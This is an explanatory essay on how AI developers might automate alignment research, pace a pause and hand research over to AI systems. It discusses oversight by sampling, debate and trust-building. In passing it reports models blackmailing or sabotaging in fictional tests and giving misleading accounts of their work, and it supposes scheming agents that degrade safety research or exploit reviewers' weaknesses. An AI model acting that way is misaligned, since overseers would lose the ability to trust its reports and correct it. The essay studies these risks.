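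Anthropic has studied a related question, whether good behavior learned in one setting carries over to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses the tendency of older Claude models to blackmail or sabotage people in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in dilemmas like those in the test cut misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included thoughtful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

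Training a model on cases similar to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. However, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

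Training data that was less similar to the test worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on these conversations matched the best results from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader alignment assessment. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

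Alignment training can generalize well, but developers can't assume it will. In December, Lindsey reported that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work and have no systematic evidence on how those methods will perform with more capable models.

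These results only partly answer Bowkis and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues could tell good generalization from bad because they could compare the test with separate audits. Nobody has an equivalent audit for an agent's judgment about an overall safety assessment. Behaving well in a dilemma is also a different skill from judging evidence well.

Developers might get around this by training an agent on easy research questions, testing it on moderately hard ones that experts can answer, and using the results to predict how it will do on the hardest ones, which experts can't answer. The results are good evidence if the agent has learned to find the truth. But an agent that has learned to convince experts would get the same scores wherever the experts are right, and would go wrong only on the hardest questions.

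A theory of how models generalize would help distinguish these cases. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now studies the basic science of generalization, alongside work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A company with a total lead of 2 to 9 months might use up that lead before even the 6-to-18-month work produces results.

### Breaking a judgment into smaller ones

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work that they could not judge unaided. Simple versions include selecting and training reviewers, and requiring agents to point out the most important decisions in their work. Another is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues expect such measures to help but not to be enough.

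More ambitious proposals use decomposition, which splits a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, one AI defends a research result and another attacks it. The attacker picks the claim it considers weakest, the defender breaks that claim into smaller steps, and they continue until they disagree about a step simple enough for a person to check. If each claim rests on ten others and the argument is four levels deep, there are 10,000 claims at the bottom, but the judge may need to examine only one. People would need far less time to review a result, which would help a great deal if review limits how much research a safety window produces.

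Bowkis and colleagues have two doubts about using these methods for safety assessments. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the agent that the company wants to release, whereas existing methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each question. Second, they accept that decomposition is useful as long as the smaller questions are easier than the original one, but consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

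Their other doubt is about combining the answers. Debate was designed for deductive arguments, where the conclusion follows if every step is correct. Correlated errors do little damage there. If an argument has ten steps and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is at least 90% certain, however the errors are related. A safety assessment instead uses several tests so that one can catch what another misses. If ten tests each miss a scheming agent 10% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Existing scalable oversight methods offer no good way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

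There are two reasons to expect better methods for evaluating this kind of work. The first is commercial, since companies need to evaluate difficult AI work in many fields, including biology and capabilities research. That motive helps alignment less than it seems to, because a drug company eventually finds out whether its drug works and can manage with less reliable evaluation until then. The second is that agents can help to improve the methods, which Leike says is why the first Anthropic experiment used weak-to-strong supervision. Most alignment research is not crisp, and progress on weak-to-strong supervision would let agents work on fuzzier problems where people can provide only weak supervision.

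Researchers can also test oversight methods on questions that are hard for the judge but not for everyone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking non-experts to evaluate, with AI assistance, a task that only specialists can evaluate unaided, and comparing their verdicts with the specialists'. Researchers could also use completed research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. Either test would show how much a method helps when the right answer is known, but a method that lets a layperson match a specialist may not let a specialist judge work beyond any human's ability.

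Another proposal would reduce the number of papers to review. An agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies meant to capture the original findings. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and its accuracy would be the score. If 20 studies could replace 1,000 papers, the 50 reviewers in the earlier example could spend ten person-days on each study and finish in four working days instead of 20. But the score measures agreement with the original papers, so if those papers all rely on a false assumption, the new studies can get a perfect score and still be wrong.

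## Deciding how far to trust AI researchers

When a group can't use a score to check a result, either someone reads it or the group relies on it unread. The more the group trusts its AI researchers, the more of their work it can use without reading. Trust is therefore an input to research, like labor and compute, and it limits how much AI work the group can use in a day.

### How trust multiplies reviewers' time

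Suppose that 50 reviewers can each judge one result a day. If they read everything, they clear 50 results a day. If they trust the agents enough to read a random 5% and accept the rest, they clear 1,000:

results cleared per day = results read per day ÷ share read

In the earlier example of 1,000 projects with specifications ready, review took 20 of the 21 working days. Reviewing a 5% sample takes one day, so the whole batch takes two.

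When reviewers read only a sample of the results, they miss the flaws in the rest. If 2% of results have serious flaws, a batch of 1,000 contains 20 flawed results. Reviewers who read 5% of the batch will, on average, read one of these and leave 19 unread. The table assumes that reviewers recognize every flaw in the results they read.

| Share read | Results cleared per day | Flawed results that pass unread per day |
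|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 1 |
| 20% | 250 | 4 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 19 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 99 |

Whether 19 is too many depends on how much harm a flawed result does. Suppose a flawed result does *h* times as much harm as a sound one does good, and a fraction *f* of results have flaws. Using an unread result is then worthwhile on average if

*h* < (1 − *f*)/*f*

If 2% of results are flawed, the limit is 49. A bad idea for a small experiment wastes a few hours of computing, which is well within the limit. The harm from a mistake in the evidence for releasing a dangerous system could easily exceed it, so people should read all of that evidence. A group can therefore trust the same agent to different degrees on different work. The formula treats each flaw separately, so it understates the danger when many results share the same flaw.

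AI labor can reduce the number of flawed results that nobody reads. If an AI monitor picks the 50 most suspicious results for people to read, and half of the 20 flawed ones are among them, 10 get through instead of 19. But the group then also relies on the monitor, so people need to read some randomly chosen results as well to find out what the monitor misses.

### Competence, honesty and effort

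Trusting an AI researcher can mean believing that it is competent, that it is honest, or that it tries as hard on work nobody can check as on work that will be checked. Evidence for one of these often isn't evidence for the others. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 did excellent work when a server scored every result, but it often gave misleading accounts of its work on very hard tasks.

Competence is the easiest quality to measure. An unskilled agent makes mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, so reviewers who know the subject well enough can estimate its error rate from a random sample of its work. Honesty takes more work to establish. If an agent reports a failed experiment as a success, a reviewer who reads only the report will miss it, so someone has to rerun a share of the experiments.

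An AI researcher's effort is hardest to measure on work that can't be checked. An agent trained on scored tasks may do its best on scored work and settle for something plausible elsewhere. A sample of its checkable work would then look excellent but provide no evidence about the rest. A scheming AI could also deliberately degrade safety research, and then good test results would no longer be evidence of good work.

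### Judging the output and judging the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith describes the goal as AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Following Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He expects it to be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. People can keep supervising it, so having one does not imply a handoff.

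He thinks the effort could fail in three ways. People might be unable to tell good research from bad, perhaps because an agent plays to their biases or because they don't know what to make of its work. The AI might scheme, which is a separate danger because it would be working against the people overseeing it. Or a developer might have too little time, compute, staff or data. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts who can give feedback.

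Most of his essay concerns evaluation. People can evaluate an output, such as a textbook on string theory, by reading it and trying to follow the claims. They can also evaluate the process that produced it, for example by considering the authors' reputation and the peer review. They usually combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but only if the suspect seems unable to invent a story that good.

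Judging the process that produces results can save time over reading each result, because one judgment applies to everything the process produces. If reading a result takes one person-day, 50 people who spend 20 days studying how an agent works could have read 1,000 results in that time. If the agent then produces 20,000 results, the study has taken as much time as reading 5% of them. They have to repeat at least part of the study when a new model replaces the agent.

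Reviewers of human research already rely on trust in the researcher, since they usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good work. Carlsmith points out that they may lack this assurance about an AI, so the same paper may need closer reading if an agent wrote it. Developers can look for such assurance by studying how an AI's behavior carries over from easy tasks to harder ones, or by examining its internal reasoning. If they could see that an AI was trying its hardest, they would have strong evidence of good faith even on work they could not judge, but they would still not know whether the AI was competent.

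#### Using experiments to improve the judging of ideas

Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or check by formal methods such as proof. He calls the rest conceptual research and defines it by how people evaluate it, not by the skill it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside his definition because others could test its predictions. Philosophy and futurism fall within it, since people in those fields mostly have to evaluate claims by thinking and arguing, and their disagreements tend to last.

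His strategy is to automate empirical alignment research first and then use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them and test whether AI assistance helps those people notice them. They could also build a simulated society, ask AI systems to forecast what will happen in it and run it forward to check the forecasts. Automated researchers could carry out a huge number of such experiments and invent new ones.

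Carlsmith argues that this strategy isn't circular, because developers could build a conceptual researcher without first doing much conceptual research, just as they could build an AI physicist without doing much physics. The analogy shows that the strategy is possible, but not that it works. The experiments provide little evidence about mistakes that nobody has noticed, because somebody already knew how to make the planted ones.

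If developers cannot rule out scheming, evidence about the process becomes less reliable and they have to depend more on checking outputs, which is another reason to begin with experiments and proofs. Carlsmith still considers extra time extremely valuable, even for a developer that has automated alignment research, because doing that research frantically while AI capabilities grow rapidly is very dangerous.

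### Handing over research in stages

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026), Greenblatt examines how to make a handoff to AI systems safer. In a full handoff, people rely on AI systems for everything and could no longer control them if they turned out to be badly misaligned. Both the reliance and the loss of control can increase gradually. In a partial handoff, people might let AI systems run the alignment research but keep making the strategic decisions. Greenblatt expects people to hand over some tasks well before a full handoff.

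He suggests that a reasonable target is AI systems whose skill and judgment match those of top human safety researchers. They do not have to be perfect, because one of their main tasks is to improve themselves and their successors. They do have to be in what he calls the "basin of good deference", which means they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that the next systems they build are more so.

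The starting point matters so much because flaws can shrink or grow over successive generations of AI. Suppose each generation passes on 70% as many flaws as it has. After five generations, about 17% of the original number remain. If each generation instead passes on 110%, there are 61% more flaws after five generations than at the start. Two starting systems could look much alike in tests even if flaws would shrink over the generations that follow one and grow over those that follow the other.

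Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he is unsure how it works and how easy it is to reach. Without such a basin, people could still hand over other tasks, but not the task of making later AI systems trustworthy.

Leading safety researchers disagree strongly, so it is unclear whose judgment the AI systems should match. Greenblatt thinks that the judgment of any of several thoughtful researchers would do, and that experiments would settle many of their disputes. A poor choice might make the work perhaps five times slower. He adds that a plan relying on human researchers would have the same problem. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers such a plan, but in a window of a few months, a fivefold slowdown could leave the work unfinished.

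### Tests for work that nobody can check

To find out whether AI systems are ready for a handoff, Greenblatt wants to test their behavior on tasks resembling the work they would take over. He assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, since these tests are unlikely to be reliable for an AI that is trying to mislead its testers. The tests need questions that are hard to judge in general but for which someone happens to have a good answer. There are several possible sources:

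- **Fields that experts know well.** An AI works on a subject such as string theory, in which people have much more experience than in alignment, and experts score what it produces.
- **Unpublished research.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk both have conceptual work that they never published. Testers can ask an AI to reproduce or improve on it.
- **Rediscovery.** Developers keep a known idea out of the training data, or train a model only on older data, and see whether it finds the idea again.

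All of these methods have limits. Expert scoring takes up the time of people who are already scarce. Unpublished research is limited, and an AI may learn the answers if developers also train on it. Rediscovery may require training a separate model. Strategic decisions are harder to test with any of these methods, because there are few past examples with a known right answer. Greenblatt suggests that people could keep making those decisions for a while and accept that this slows the AI systems down.

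#### Testing whether supervision makes too much difference

Developers also need to know whether an AI has learned to do good work or only to satisfy its supervisors. To test this, Greenblatt proposes training one version of a model with deliberately hurried reviewers and another with careful ones, then having the best available experts judge both. If the first version does much worse, it has probably learned to exploit its reviewers' weaknesses, and the second may have learned to exploit weaknesses that no expert can see. If the two perform about equally well, developers have more reason to expect good work even where no reviewer can check it.

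Ideally, developers would plot how performance changes with the quality of supervision and the difficulty of the task. Greenblatt doubts the measurements will be so clean. Developers may also adjust a model until it passes their particular tests, so he recommends holding back a different set of tests to check whether the improvement is real.

#### Why a long trial is easy to run and hard to judge

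After a handoff, AI systems might work for months without much human help. Greenblatt says developers could have time for a trial a fifth as long, which would be one month for a five-month handoff. If the agents work at 50 times human speed, each can do about four years of sequential work in that month, so he does not think the length of the task is the main difficulty.

The main difficulty is that checking a project of that size may take people many months or even years if it involves messy conceptual reasoning. If judging takes a tenth as long as doing the work, an expert would need five months to judge the work from the one-month trial. Splitting the judging among several experts saves time only if each can judge a part without understanding the whole.

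Greenblatt expects such tests to provide useful evidence but not high assurance. He thinks the process will probably be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months, and much easier if they have a few years. The process depends on human labor and research taste, which AI systems cannot replace until people trust their judgment.

The company running the tests may also have reasons to prefer a less honest AI. A truthful, well-informed system might tell the staff that their company has been reckless, and Greenblatt worries that the company would train it not to.

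### Comparing AI researchers with the people they replace

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2025 that people in his field should aim to "pass the buck" to AI. By his definition, a developer has done this when AI agents perform most of its research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. A developer can reach this point without deciding to. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, people may still formally approve each release, but they cannot keep up with the work. The 50 reviewers in the earlier example would read one result in 200.

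Clymer asks whether passing the buck to AI agents is safer than continuing with human oversight, not whether it is safe in absolute terms. He argues that it is safer if the agents are more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable in every way that matters for the task. By trustworthy, he means that an agent's behavior in tests is representative of its later behavior. People also make mistakes and leak secrets, so keeping them involved is not automatically safer.

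He expects capability to be fairly easy to show. Staff would use the agents for several months, and developers would check whether a model trained without the safety research of 2024 could rediscover its results. For trustworthiness he offers four arguments that a developer could combine:

- The agents begin roughly aligned and will keep one another that way.
- Automatic safeguards would prevent harm for a time even if the agents were misaligned.
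- AI systems under human supervision have already studied the decision so thoroughly that further supervised research would add little.
- The agents have incentives to behave at least as safely as people would.

Clymer's first argument, which resembles Greenblatt's basin, is that agents that behave well at the start will try to preserve their good behavior, and that each new task is only slightly harder than the last. He compares this to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a small push. He says he does not know whether the comparison holds, but argues that AI agents could investigate the question as effectively as human researchers.

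Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI that learned from their judgments. Clymer replied that developers can train agents to imitate how good researchers improve their views over time, instead of the views they hold today. This is a better target, but developers would still have to recognize which changes of mind are good.

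Another reader objected to Clymer's suggestion that several copies of an AI able to do three months of work could together build one able to do six months. The reader argued that some work has to happen in sequence and that short-lived copies can pass along only limited understanding. Clymer replied that the example was an illustration and that he did not expect developers to proceed that way.

His relative standard helps a developer choose between two options, but both may be dangerous. The comparison also depends on pace. Human oversight looks poor at 10,000 results a day because nobody can read that much, but the same people could read everything if the developer slowed the agents to 50 a day. A developer that can slow down should include that option in the comparison before concluding that its people have become useless.

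### Whether smarter AI would add any research

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap suggests that beyond a certain point, smarter AI might not produce any more research. It describes a company whose AI systems are capable enough for a handoff but not yet trustworthy enough. People still supervise the work, so they have to hold the agents back until they understand the latest results well enough to be sure those results are correct. Review is then the slowest stage, and smarter AI speeds up only execution.

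Greenblatt makes a similar argument against waiting for faster AI before a handoff. Suppose people need three months to understand and check the research, and the rest would take human researchers 20 months. An AI that works 20 times as fast does its part in a month, so the whole job takes four months. An AI that works 500 times as fast needs about a day, so the job takes three months and a day. The second AI is 25 times as fast as the first but shortens the whole job by only 24%.

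Adding reviewers may not help much, because understanding also has serial steps. Suppose a theory has 12 ideas, each of which takes a week to learn and depends on the one before. Fifty people can study it at once, but each still needs 12 weeks. If agents add an idea every working day, the readers will have 60 more to learn when they finish the first 12.

The roadmap's claim is most plausible for conceptual research under close supervision. It is less convincing for tasks where people can rely on a proof checker or a good set of tests, because they don't need to follow how an agent reached its result. Smarter agents might also explain their work better, although Greenblatt is unsure that methods for helping people review AI work will make review much faster in every important field.

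A smarter AI could also make fewer mistakes. If the share of flawed results fell from 2% to 1%, the 50 reviewers could clear about 1,950 results a day instead of 1,000, with the same 19 flaws among the results they don't read. But they would first have to establish that the share had fallen.

According to the roadmap, a developer should keep making its AI more capable if AI ability rather than human understanding limits the research, and if the developer can still control the resulting AI. But Greenblatt expects more capable AI systems to be more likely to scheme, and newer models already do more of their reasoning without writing it out. People could therefore become willing to accept a smaller share of a more capable AI's work unread, and the group could end up using less research than before.

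### How long it takes to build trust

AI labor can speed up much of the work of building trust. Agents can write tests, rerun experiments, plant errors for reviewers to find, and point out doubtful steps in an argument. They can complete a long trial project in weeks. But people still need time to read the results, argue about them, and correct their own misunderstandings, and some problems appear only after months of use.

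In the sampling example, reviewers read randomly chosen results and find no serious flaws. The table shows how long they must continue before they can be 95% confident that the share of results with serious flaws is below a given level. The last column assumes, for illustration, that AI assistance lets each reviewer judge four results a day instead of one.

| Share of flawed results to rule out | Results to read without finding a flaw | Working days for 50 reviewers | Working days with AI assistance |
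|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.3% | 998 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 600 | 150 |

The smaller the share of flawed results, the more harm a mistake can do before people need to read every result. If 0.1% are flawed, using unread results is worthwhile on average as long as a flawed result does less than 999 times as much harm as a sound one does good. These figures cover only flaws that reviewers can recognize. If all 50 reviewers would miss the same kind of flaw, 600 days of reading will not reveal it.

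The count also has to start again, at least in part, whenever a new model replaces the old one. Reviewers without AI assistance need 60 working days to rule out a share of 0.1%. If a company replaces its AI researchers every two months, reviewers have only 40 working days with each model. Keeping the same model for one more month would give them the 60 days they need.

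## When in the window a month is worth most

An extra month with the same model is worth more at some points in the window than at others. Fifty people working without AI get about as much done in one month as in the next, so the timing of an extra month matters little. It matters much more once AI does the research, because the workforce keeps improving.

Suppose a developer can stop its capabilities research for one month. If it stops when AI makes safety work three times faster, its staff can do as much safety work that month as they would in three months without AI. If it waits until AI makes the work ten times faster, they can do ten months' worth. Waiting also gives researchers a better subject to study, because the later AI is closer to the systems they are worried about. But a more capable AI is better at deceiving people and harder to correct.

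In this example, waiting gains seven months of ordinary safety work. If waiting also adds a 2% chance of catastrophe, it is worthwhile only if that work reduces the later risk by more than about two percentage points. Nobody can estimate either number well, so plans for using a window rely on a rule of thumb about when to stop.

### The roadmap's four phases

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap offers such a rule for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. It divides the period into four phases.

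| Phase | When it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | It has already begun | AI is too weak to transform safety research, and staff get ready |
| Mitigation and elicitation | AI speeds up the labor of AI research about threefold | Staff guard against scheming and get as much safety work out of AI as they can, while capabilities keep growing |
| Pause | AI is just capable enough for a handoff | The company stops raising general capabilities and spends most of its lead on safety |
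| After the handoff | AI systems take over safety research and strategy | The company's staff no longer need an overall strategy |

The roadmap calls the level at which the pause begins "Min-H", the minimum for a handoff. An AI at Min-H has enough general ability that a handoff would work if it were also aligned. It can at least automate AI research and continuing safety work. People don't have to trust it yet, since the pause is meant to make it trustworthy.

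The case for stopping at Min-H is that AI labor makes each month of a later pause more productive, while capability beyond that point adds danger and isn't needed for a handoff. This default depends on the company being able to control its AI systems well enough on the way there that most of the risk comes afterwards.

#### When to stop earlier or later

The assumption fails if control methods stop working before AI reaches Min-H. The company could then pause at the last level it can control, but its AI would not be capable enough to take over the work. According to the roadmap, a company with a short lead should probably accept some risk of losing control earlier to have more time at Min-H.

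A company with a large lead has time for both an earlier pause and one at Min-H. Stopping early also gives up little of the lead if the company has poor security and its rivals advance mainly by stealing its models and methods, because they slow down when it does. The roadmap suggests that American companies in this position could match the pace that China would reach on its own.

A company might also continue past Min-H because it can reliably prevent scheming in more capable systems but still needs their help to finish preparing for a handoff. Or it might want to avoid a handoff altogether. One alternative is whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human mind on a computer so that people can think at AI speed. The roadmap gives a very low-confidence guess that this would take three to five years, even with powerful AI and a huge, well-funded effort. A company with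 a lead of a few months has almost no chance of finishing it.

Under Plan D, a safety team that can't make the company pause might have to wait for a more capable AI before it can finish even basic preparations for a handoff.

The authors expect real companies to get the timing wrong in both directions, probably raising capabilities past these thresholds too quickly yet keeping people formally in charge for too long. People would then lose track of events without having decided on a handoff, and the company would continue past the point where a pause is most useful.

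### Recognizing the moment to pause

A developer can pause at a threshold only if it notices that it has reached one. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. If research is going ten times faster than usual, a developer that notices a month late has gone ten months of ordinary progress past the point where it meant to stop.

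Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits on capability, and that each lab not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a certain milestone. The length of a pause would depend on how fast safety research goes. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

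In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but he sees drawbacks in using loss to set a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab could therefore keep its loss above the limit and still make its AI much better at research, unless the other measurements in Pachocki's proposal detected the improvement.

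### How the same labor shortens a pause

AI labor makes each month of a pause more productive, but it also helps rivals catch up sooner. Suppose a developer is *L* months ahead, meaning that its closest rival would need *L* months at the ordinary pace to reach the developer's present level. If AI makes the rival's research *f* times faster, the rival needs only *L*/*f* months. Safety work goes *s* times faster during that time, so

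safety work during the pause = *s* × *L*/*f*

The result is in months of ordinary safety work, and the table applies the formula to a six-month lead. The last two columns show how much safety work one more month would add. The first of these assumes the developer starts another month ahead, and the second assumes the rival arrives a calendar month later.

| Safety speed-up (*s*) | Rival's speed-up (*f*) | Length of pause | Safety work done | Added by a month of lead | Added by a calendar month |
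|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 10 | 3 | 2 months | 20 months | 3.3 months | 10 months |
| 10 | 10 | 18 days | 6 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| 3 | 10 | 18 days | 1.8 months | 0.3 months | 3 months |

In the last row, AI makes safety work three times faster, yet the pause produces less than a third of the work the same staff would have done in six months if nobody had AI. An extra calendar month is still worth three times as much as it would be without AI. AI labor can therefore reduce the total safety work done during a lead while making each remaining month more valuable.

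The difference between the last two columns matters to anyone trying to gain time. If the rival is working ten times faster than usual, being another month ahead delays its arrival by only three days, while a binding agreement to wait another 30 days delays it by 30 days however fast it works.

#### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats both speed-ups as constant, but the rival's AI improves as the rival catches up. If the rival's research starts at three times its usual speed and the speed-up doubles every month, the rival closes a six-month gap in about five and a half weeks instead of two months. With *s* at 10, the pause then produces 12.5 months of safety work instead of 20. The leader's AI improves less in that time because the leader has stopped raising its capabilities.

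A single value for *s* also doesn't show which steps AI can't speed up. In the earlier example, a group trains four models in sequence. Each run takes ten working days, and staff then review the results. In a pause of two months, or 40 working days, the group can finish three of the four rounds. In 18 days, or 12 working days, it can train the first model but can't finish reviewing the results.

The formula counts only the work done during the pause, although people also use AI for safety research in the roadmap's second phase. It also treats *f* as beyond the leader's control, but a rival that steals the leader's models, or pays to use them, gets part of its speed-up from the leader. In that case, the leader could lengthen the pause by improving security or keeping its best model private.

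### How much capabilities research has sped up

The best public evidence on the pace of capabilities research comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

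The estimate comes from an index that Anthropic uses to track its models' capabilities. Since October 2025 the models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and including other companies' models gives 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

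A company can also speed up for reasons other than AI labor. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean that AI labor alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. But METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

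Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That is a reason to think rivals could achieve a similar speed-up if they learned the same methods.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used the amount of code merged at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents had increased researchers' output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculated that, on standard economic assumptions and if the code is of the same quality, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, overall progress could have sped up by less, because it also depends on compute.

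If a rival could match METR's central estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, a six-month lead would last three months. It would last about four and a half months at a speed-up of 1.3, and two months at a speed-up of 3. These speed-ups are much smaller than tenfold, but Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

#### Which kind of research speeds up first

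Nobody has published a comparable estimate of *s* for safety research at a leading lab. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work midway, as Bot Mutiny reports.

One forecast is that AI will speed up most capabilities research before it speeds up most safety research. Chen and colleagues pointed out that feedback is easier to get in capabilities research, which is a reason to expect this. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, on which AI agents do best. The roadmap describes an extreme case in which AI is comparatively very bad at conceptual research that people cannot easily check. AI would then have to become much better at everything else before it was ready for a handoff, and it might already have sped up capabilities research enormously by the time the pause began.

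Greenblatt, however, argues in his Redwood Research essay on deferring to AIs that research on making AI systems fit for that role gains more from additional thinking, relative to compute, than capabilities research does. He therefore expects this research to benefit more as AI labor becomes abundant.

If both expectations are right, the ratio of *s* to *f* first falls and then rises. Suppose the speed-ups for safety and capabilities start at 2 and 3, move to 3 and 10, and later reach 30 and 15. A pause that used a six-month lead would produce 4 months of ordinary safety work at the first point, 1.8 at the second and 12 at the third. The developer would do worst by pausing at the second point, when AI is already good at improving AI but not yet much help with the harder parts of safety. Waiting for the third point would be better only if the developer could still control its AI by then.

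### The lead that AI systems need after a handoff

A developer can't use up its whole lead before the handoff, because the AI systems that take over have to keep their successors aligned while rivals continue to advance. That takes more work than improving capabilities alone, and Greenblatt calls the extra work the "deference-goodness tax". He measures it as the research effort needed to keep AI systems trustworthy and competent at managing the situation, compared with the effort needed to make them more capable.

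Suppose a company would need two months of its whole research effort to make its AI capable enough to stabilize the situation. If keeping the AI systems trustworthy takes half as much effort as improving their capabilities (a tax of 50%), they need one more month. If it takes ten times as much, which Greenblatt considers possible, they need 20 more months. The tax could also be close to zero if people had found alignment methods that keep working as AI improves.

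The company does not need to hold all of this time in reserve at the handoff, because the AI systems can gain more by negotiating with rivals, advocating for new policies or sharing alignment methods that make other companies' systems safer. The reserve only has to last until these efforts produce more time.

Greenblatt guesses that after a good start, AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. At 30 times human speed, each system could do two and a half years of sequential thinking in that month, and he thinks such systems might be faster still. He puts a question mark after the 90%, and the guess does not cover the difficulty of getting a good start. If people hand over to the wrong systems, the result could be a catastrophe that no amount of lead time held in reserve would prevent.

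If the AI systems need a reserve of *r* calendar months, the formula for the pause becomes

safety work before the handoff = *s* × (*L*/*f* − *r*)

With a six-month lead, if *s* is 10 and *f* is 3, keeping one month in reserve cuts the safety work from 20 months to 10. If *s* is 3 and *f* is 10, the same lead lasts only 18 days, which is too short to keep a month in reserve.

How to divide a longer lead between preparation and reserve depends on how much each raises the chance of success. If *p* is the chance of a good start and *q* is the chance of success after one, the overall chance is *p* × *q*. Suppose *p* is 60% and *q* is 90%, which gives 54%. A month of extra preparation that raises *p* to 70% would bring the total to 63%, while a month of extra reserve that raises *q* to 95% would bring it to only 57%. If Greenblatt's guess is roughly right, most of the lead beyond the first month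 of reserve should go into preparing the handoff. He expects people won't know how much reserve the AI systems need and will have to guess when the time comes.

### A decade or a few months

Plan A calls for far more time than any lead would provide. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that superintelligence should arrive over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said a delay would also give society more time to prepare.

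In the Plan A scenario, the American and Chinese governments monitor nearly all AI chips and raise a shared limit on capabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the scenario, describes a pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. The roadmap would have a single company pause at close to the same level. The main difference is that Plan A's pause lasts years, until about 2040.

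Plan A is slow because researchers first have to make the AI systems trustworthy enough for people to rely on their work. Governments and companies also have to decide which values the systems should have and how far they should follow orders, and the economy has to adjust as AI becomes able to do most white-collar jobs. Labor isn't what makes the plan slow, because once the systems are trustworthy enough, they can put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment.

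There are also reasons not to wait much longer than a decade:

- International agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, though the START treaties on nuclear weapons survived for decades.
- The authors estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A country that secretly used the remaining 1.5% might need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.
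- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually a small and easily hidden computing cluster could train a dangerous AI.
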